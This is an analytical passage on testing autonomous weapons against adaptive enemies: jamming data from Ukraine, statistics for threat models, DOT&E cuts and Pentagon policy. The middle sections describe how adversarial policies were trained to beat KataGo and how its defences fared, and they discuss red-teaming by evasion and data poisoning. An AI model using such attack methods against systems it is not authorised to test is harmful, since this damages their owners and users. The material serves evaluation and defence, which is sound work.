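Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a House subcommittee that the Excalibur shell's efficiency in hitting targets fell from 70% to 6% after six weeks. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation. His statement doesn't specify how many shells were fired, where they were fired or what counted as a hit.

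Confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a slower decline. According to Kyiv Post, they covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. Both accounts could be right if the six-week figure applies to one part of the front. The longer record is better evidence because its dates, places and sample size are known.

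Even so, the 6% is uncertain. The assessments relied on direct visual observation, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. Crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and many of those went unobserved. If observers saw 50 shells land in August and three hit, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 1% to 17%. Kyiv Post added that some misses may have come from wrong coordinates or from crews who skipped steps in programming the shell. The reported cost of a successful strike also rose only about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but a fall in the hit rate from 55% to 6% should have raised it ninefold. These doubts are more about how far the hit rate fell than whether it fell. The Japan Times (2024) reported that, according to two artillery commanders, the Ukrainian military had stopped using the affected weapons.

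The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, went through a full cycle of measure and countermeasure in about five months. Ukraine introduced it in February 2023, and within weeks jamming made some bombs miss by anywhere from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Improved guidance arrived in May. Russian forces then stepped up their countermeasures, and the hit rate fell to its low in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year. According to New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic*, both the JDAM and Excalibur reportedly began hitting targets again later, after changes in technique.

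Other weapons performed better. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but Ukraine had received them only in November 2023, so the assessments covered at most a few months of use. A version launched from the ground proved ineffective. This difference between two uses of the same bomb is a good reason to accredit simulations for specific uses.

Some drones counter jamming by recognising the target with a camera and steering themselves over the last part of the flight, without a radio link to the operator. This leaves jammers less to attack, but the enemy can try to defeat the recognition software with smoke, paint or decoys. A hit rate for such a drone therefore needs a date and a place, as Excalibur's does.

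### Building a threat model

A threat model of a jammer has to represent its physics, its software and its operators' choices. The physics is the easiest part. Engineers can measure a captured jammer's power, frequencies and antenna pattern on a bench. If they don't have one, they can still estimate a good deal from photographs and intercepted signals, because physical laws limit what any jammer can do. A GPS signal reaches the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and a 10-watt jammer 30 km away with a clear line of sight delivers about 18,000 times as much. Received jamming power falls with the square of distance, so the enemy needs four times the power to double the range.

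The software is harder to simulate. A captured jammer runs the version installed when its crew lost it. Engineers can connect it to a hardware-in-the-loop simulator and record how it responds, but they may never trigger a mode the enemy is saving for later. The enemy can also replace the software without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

The enemy's choices are the hardest part to simulate, because there is nothing to measure. The enemy decides where to place jammers, when to switch them on, and whether to let some weapons through to hide what the jammers can do. Intelligence analysts can study doctrine and past behaviour, but the enemy may not yet have made the choice they are trying to predict. A senior US official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided munitions, so the physics was no surprise. But predicting how widely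 the Russians would deploy their jammers, and how quickly they would adjust them, meant predicting their decisions.

Enemy autonomous systems are hard to simulate because their decisions come from secret code that may change with every update. Engineers can run a captured system's software thousands of times and record what it decides, which they can't do with a human commander. But those records describe only one version, and the enemy may retrain the next one on recordings of the weapon under test.

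DoDM 5000.102 covers threat models as well as other simulations (DoD, 2024). The operational test agency must therefore accredit a threat model for each official test that uses it, even if the Defense Intelligence Agency has already validated the model and the test agency relies on it for facts about the threat. When data are missing, the manual's main substitute is to validate a model part by part in the laboratory, which works for a jammer's antenna but not for the decisions of the jammer's commander.

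DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's manual for autonomous systems, tells testers to focus accreditation on how faithfully a simulation represents the weapon's performance and its environment. That instruction doesn't mention enemy behaviour, although the manual separately requires programmes to list the measures they will have to re-evaluate as threats change. An enemy who adapts also causes an error that fits neither of the manual's two kinds of uncertainty, statistical and constant, because the error grows in response to the weapon's success.

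### A fixed mix and a chosen one

Let *q*(*x*) be the share of engagements that take place under conditions *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the weapon fails under those conditions. Then

failure rate = Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Testers fix the shares *q* of the test conditions in advance. In a war, the enemy controls many of these shares and can shift them towards the conditions with the highest failure rate *f*. An enemy with complete control could raise the overall failure rate to the largest value of *f*(*x*), however rare those conditions were in the original mix.

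Suppose Excalibur hits 70% of its targets without jamming and 5% with it. January's overall hit rate of 55% would then mean that the Russians were jamming 23% of the shots, and August's 6% would mean that they were jamming 98%, with no change in the shell itself. A simulation that predicted January's hit rate perfectly would have been badly wrong by August unless someone had updated the share of shots it assumed were jammed.

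The effect is greater for rare flaws. If a weapon always fails under conditions that occur once in a million random engagements, a billion simulated runs will measure that rate to within a few per cent. But an enemy who discovers those conditions and can reproduce them at will can make the weapon fail nearly every time. The buyer therefore needs to know how hard it would be for an enemy to find the flaw, and the flaw's frequency is a poor guide to that.

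For example, suppose the enemy controls 20 things about an engagement, such as whether a decoy is hot or cold, and each has two settings. The weapon fails under only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, or about one in a million. If each unsuccessful attempt rules out only the combination tried, finding the right one takes about half a million engagements on average. But if each correct setting makes the weapon miss by a little more, and the enemy can see where it lands, they can change one setting at a time and find the combination in at most 21 engagements. At the rate Ukrainian crews fired Excalibur shells, that would take about two days. An enemy with a captured weapon could do the same search on a test bench.

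*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies simplified poker games in which an adversary removes some of a trained player's moves, much as jamming removes a weapon's options. It reports that choosing which moves to remove gave the adversary 2.2 times the advantage of removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The players did not recover with further training. If the same trend held for weapons, which have vastly more states, random testing would understate the danger by an even larger factor, though card games are weak evidence for that.

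Adaptive stress testing is closer to an enemy's search for weaknesses than random runs are. But it looks for the most likely failure under the conditions the weapon would ordinarily meet, and an enemy has no reason to prefer likely conditions.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The clearest experiments come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and before each move it uses a neural network to explore possible continuations. Researchers count the positions it explores as "visits", and with a few thousand visits per move it is far stronger than any human.

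Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule, and it exploited a different flaw. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the attacker captured it. The second attack also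 worked against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no look-ahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so looking further ahead isn't a practical defence.

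The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo could beat professionals and still lose to it, so tests against increasingly strong ordinary opponents would not have revealed the flaw. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning also gave little warning, typically staying above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but a person could then use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games. The trained attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs that it had not played in training.

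These results apply only partly to weapons. The attacker could test any position on KataGo's network as often as it liked, and the network never changed. An enemy wouldn't normally have such access to a secret weapon, though capturing a working one could provide it. But Go restricts an attacker more than war does, because a player can only pass or place one stone at a time on a board of known size, whereas an enemy in war can change almost anything about the scene.

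### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After further training against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a variation on the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was a later version of the Go program KataGo, with more than twice as much training to resist attacks as the earlier version. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training each side against the latest version of the other. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness.

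| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More training on known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the attackers in the first two rows took about 6% and under 5% of the computing power that went into the programs they beat. The first attacker found a new flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Most of the other attacks used some form of the ring. Human players consider these variations minor and equally easy to counter, but a network that had learned to stop one form often failed against another.

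The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, the defender lost a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. A different attacker, which took about a quarter as much compute to train as the defender, still won 42% at 65,536. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two types, which Tseng and colleagues report was more robust but still vulnerable.

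For weapon testers, the important result is the difference between known and new attacks. Defending against a known attack was easy and effective, so a weapon that defeats every countermeasure in its test plan may have learned to defeat only those. Its score against an attacker trained after the weapon's software was frozen would be far more informative.

### Red teams and learned opponents

A human red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat the weapon by any means it can think of. DoDM 5000.101 requires something similar in live fire testing, which must include evasion (misleading the software with altered inputs), data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), and attempts to extract information from the software.

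An attack that works both in simulation and on the range proves that a flaw exists. A red team's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that there are none. Two teams that work separately can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. If one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

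KataGo's history shows the risk of relying on human testers alone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did. Most of those users wanted a practice partner and weren't looking for weaknesses, so a paid red team might have done better. Once a learned opponent had found the attack, humans could carry it out easily. A sensible programme would use learned opponents to search for attacks and human experts to judge which ones an enemy could carry out.

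A learned opponent also helps testers measure how exploitable a weapon is. In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much it loses to the best possible opponent, beyond what it would lose with perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but any trained attacker's results put a lower limit on it. Testers could therefore report that an attacker with a given amount of computing power and kind of access beat the weapon in, say, 30% of simulated engagements. A more capable attacker might do better, so the figure is never an upper bound on the failure rate.

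Contests between two versions of a weapon's software cannot replace testing each version against an opponent trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that two closely matched programs for a card game were 28 percentage points apart against such an opponent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the measurement used only one training run per program.

A single opponent may settle on one trick, so Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of varied opponents. They didn't test that idea, but their nine-round defence shows one of the difficulties. Almost all the attackers it produced used the ring, and training them took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Another option is to search directly for situations in which a program does badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does this with a method called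 MADRID, which needs no training and works with any type of agent.

An opponent trained against a simulated weapon may also learn to exploit errors in the simulator, as a fighter agent can. Go programs don't have this problem because they play on an exact copy of the real board. Testers would have to reproduce the simulated opponent's best attacks on the range before treating them as flaws in the weapon.

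### Worst cases and limits on use

Worst-case analysis replaces the enemy's expected behaviour with the most damaging choice on a list. Suppose a weapon can find its target by GPS or by camera, and the enemy can respond with jamming or smoke. The table gives invented hit rates.

| Guidance | Enemy jams | Enemy uses smoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | 10% | 80% |
| Camera | 75% | 20% |

Against the enemy's best response, a weapon that always uses GPS hits only 10% of the time, and one that always uses its camera hits only 20%. If the weapon selects between them at random, using GPS in 44% of attacks and the camera in the rest, it hits 46% of the time whichever response the enemy picks. The enemy can't lower that rate by learning the percentages, as long as they don't know which one the weapon will use in a particular attack.

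The guarantee holds only for the responses on the list. If the enemy jams and uses smoke together, and the hit rates are then 10% and 20%, no mixture does better than 20%. The guarantee also depends on the four numbers, which come from the simulation whose accuracy is in question. Worst-case analysis is therefore most convincing where physical limits make it possible to account for every response. Engineers can say how strong a jammer can be if it has to run on a vehicle's generator, but they can't list every object that might confuse a classifier.

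Limits on where a weapon may operate reduce the consequences of a failure. If commanders use an anti-ship weapon only in waters closed to civilian traffic, a flaw that makes it attack fishing boats will do less harm, even if nobody knows about the flaw. Testers can check the limit with ordinary engineering methods. However, if the weapon uses GPS to enforce the boundary, the enemy can spoof the signal, and the enemy can still place jammers and decoys inside the permitted area. A limit can support a claim about who is at risk, but not about how often the weapon will hit its target.

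### Updating from combat data

Patt argues for responding quickly to an enemy's adaptations. He testified that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, and that a new weapon is at its best for about two weeks. He said Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50% efficiency, while those that relied on companies struggled to reach 20%. The comparison supports his case, but units with programmers may also have had better pilots or equipment, and he didn't define efficiency.

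Combat data can quickly reveal a collapse in a shell's hit rate. A shell that still hit 55% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of hitting at most once in ten observed shots, so such a result is strong evidence that the rate has fallen. If the true rate has fallen to 6%, ten shots will produce one that bad 88% of the time. But measuring the new rate to within 10 percentage points could take nearly a hundred observed shots, and by then the enemy may have changed methods again.

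Fast updates conflict with the accreditation procedure. DOT&E requires 30 days' notice for a validation plan, which is longer than Patt's two weeks. DoDM 5000.101 allows for change after a weapon enters service. Programmes have to set criteria that trigger new tests, and testers have to support the ability to return to an earlier version of the software if a new one causes problems.

A programme could save time by accrediting the parts of a threat model separately. The way radio waves spread over terrain doesn't change when the enemy rewrites a jammer's software, so testers could keep that part and replace only the jammer's behaviour. They would still base the new behaviour on a few weeks of observations from a battlefield where many shots go unobserved.

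## Independent review of simulation evidence in the Pentagon

A test agency that receives a new jammer model every few weeks has to decide each time whether the evidence is good enough to accredit it. Accreditation is a judgment about how much error to accept, so no formula can settle it. In the United States, a service's operational test agency usually decides, often for a weapon that the same service is eager to field. DOT&E is the main check on these decisions, and it has lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025.

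### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross attribute the decision to scandals over weapons testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In 1986, Congress made the office responsible for live fire testing after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, which makes it harder for a service to hide a bad result.

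DOT&E reviews a simulation's validation plan beforehand and does its own analysis of the data afterwards. It needs the raw data for that analysis because averages can hide errors, such as the invented seeker simulation's poor predictions in haze.

The office can also disagree with the test agency because it considers the whole evaluation. In 2024, for example, it judged the missile-defence modelling inadequate even though the test agency had accredited most models of the system's parts.

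These conclusions get much of their influence from being made public. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called DOT&E "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly. He doubted that the Air Force's own test agency had enough influence to get problems fixed.

### Fewer posts and a shorter list

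On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that an internal review had found functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency", and that he expected to save $300 million a year.

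The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. The order cut the total to 30, but it had risen to 45 by January 2026. The table's figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit published on 30 June 2026.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
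| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Other or unassigned | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers. DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. When a programme leaves the list, the service's test agency can still accredit its simulations, but DOT&E no longer reviews the validation plan.

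The workload grew even though the list was shorter. DOT&E had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, nearly six in June 2025, and just under four after the partial recovery. The ratios are crude because they count administrative posts and leave out military personnel. But the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

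They pointed to gaps in electronic warfare in particular, according to Military Times. Those gaps matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, because a reviewer without live data on an enemy jammer needs specialist knowledge to judge whether its simulated behaviour is plausible. DOT&E has asked the services to improve their models of electronic warfare.

The reorganisation also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The GAO audit found that this disrupted access to the data for about two months. The office lost secure workspace as well, which made it harder to review classified programmes.

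GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. Action officers told its auditors that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. Military Times fairly notes that the audit identified a risk and not a confirmed case, though undocumented shortfalls would be hard for auditors to find.

In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for fielding equipment quickly. Action officers feared that the services could use this pathway to avoid operational and live fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee such programmes.

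Section 904 of Public Law 119-60 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties, but Section 218 of the same law exempts some programmes from initial operational testing. Congress also told DOT&E to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law, on the effects of the reorganisation, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

### The annual reports leave the public website

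By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's public website. Readers now need a military identity card to see them. According to Defense News, an official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military vulnerabilities from the reports.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since software can quickly collect facts scattered across decades of reports. But the removal does little to protect the old reports, because POGO found them still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, without links to them, and has made copies available. The Pentagon's argument is better for future reports, which nobody outside has copied yet.

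Secrecy would also hide problems that DOT&E's public reports help to correct. DOT&E used those reports to disclose the 65 deficiencies in the F-35 simulator and the missing reverberation models in the torpedo simulator. In the report published in March 2026, it revealed that only one of three tests of a new Navy anti-radar missile had succeeded, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*. DOT&E didn't expect the missile's initial operational test until after the Navy had declared the missile ready for service.

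Whether the law requires the annual reports to be published online is less clear than either side suggests. If a report is classified or restricted, the director must give Congress an unclassified version that needs no safeguarding. The sentence that Warren and Norcross quote doesn't mention a public website, so they rely on the intent of Congress and more than 40 years of practice. Defense News says the law requires the reports to be published online.

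### The case for speed

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times. In other words, the Pentagon should accept a higher chance of buying a flawed weapon if this spares troops from fighting without a better one.

Suppose a new interceptor drone stops 70% of attacking drones and the current weapon stops 40%, but there is a one in ten chance that a hidden flaw reduces the interceptor's rate to 20%. Its expected rate is then 65%. If testing takes a year in which the enemy launches 1,000 drones, waiting would let about 250 more of them through. In a war, that is a strong argument for fielding the interceptor immediately. The argument is much weaker if the possible flaw makes the interceptor attack friendly aircraft, because the harm could then exceed anything the current weapon causes.

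The administration also prefers evidence from exercises and combat. In September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. He said that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat would test autonomous systems and show which to expand (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). He saw Ukraine's lesson as the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*).

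Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes them as also writing that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Their caution has some basis, since Patriot had a perfect record in its peacetime tests against missile targets before it faced Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

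Large sums depend on these judgments. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uncrewed weapons, up from roughly $226 million. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command has an officially approved mission and should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

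GAO supports part of the case for speed. In December 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, using digital twins, which are simulations linked to data from a real system. Involving testers earlier, however, requires having enough of them. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet addressed any of the 13.

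Other critics question the motive for the cuts. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials cut DOT&E before proposing a huge increase in spending. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but also with the administration's stated preference for speed.

### Competitions and who runs them

West and Strasiser want competitions, as well as exercises and combat, to decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. A competition is a good way to compare weapons, but the winner's score is usually too high. Suppose ten drones each have a 60% chance of hitting a target, and each gets twenty attempts. The top scorer will hit about 76% on average, purely by luck. Testers would need new trials of the winner to estimate its hit rate fairly.

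Who runs the tests also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would go further by giving a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. The bill had not become law when the article appeared.

Combining these roles could speed up learning, because the people who find a fault could also change how units use the weapon. But the commander who wants the weapon would then be responsible for the tests, and perhaps for accrediting the simulations supporting them. That would make outside review by DOT&E more valuable than it is now.

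### Rare failures in combat records

Combat exposes a weapon to the enemy's real jammers and tactics, and it can reveal common failures quickly, as it did with Excalibur. Rare failures are much harder to measure because many may never be recorded.

Suppose a weapon has completed *n* engagements in combat with no recorded attack on a wrong target. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices and records such an attack when it happens. If *n* is large, then

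upper bound on the rate of wrong-target attacks ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*)

The table gives the bound after 10,000 engagements with no recorded attack on a wrong target.

| Chance that a wrong-target attack enters the records | Upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 3% |

For an autonomous drone, *d* could be very low. A drone that flies its last kilometre without a radio link sends back no video of what it hit, and the target may be behind enemy lines. Its crew may record a miss when the drone has struck a civilian vehicle. *d* can't be estimated from the combat log, because the log leaves out any failures that nobody recorded.

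False reports cause the opposite problem. If crews mistakenly report an attack on a wrong target once in every 200 engagements, 10,000 engagements will produce about 50 false reports, and ten real cases mixed in with them would be easy to dismiss.

Investigators could avoid both problems by choosing engagements at random and establishing what happened in each. If they found no wrong-target attacks in 300 engagements, the upper bound on the rate of such attacks would be 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 investigations, many in places investigators can't reach.

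The same records could help validate a simulator, but only if they include the conditions of each engagement, such as weather, jamming and the positions of nearby objects. Such data are hard to collect even on test ranges, and DOT&E has called for better tools to "reconstruct ground truth" there.

Combat evidence also comes after the decision to use the weapon, when soldiers and civilians already bear the risk. Robin Locksley, a former head of the Navy's operational test agency, described the agency's vision as "to prevent discovery in combat" (DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*).

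### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon is also rewriting Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to FAS, the original 2012 directive aimed to minimise the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Pentagon updated it in 2023.

Both critics and supporters of faster fielding have said the policy is out of date. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive wasn't designed for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He expected the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often. Such levels could work well for accreditation, since a mine-clearing robot needs less evidence than a weapon that chooses among vehicles on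 a crowded road.

On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth against compressing testing, verification and validation. He also raised the possibility that an adversary would manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that led an ally to restrict American access to its bases. An accident rate measured without such an adversary would underestimate that danger.

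In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The accreditation rules are in separate manuals, so loosening the directive would not repeal them. But for a programme that Section 218 exempts from initial operational testing, the directive is one of the main remaining rules that require realistic tests.
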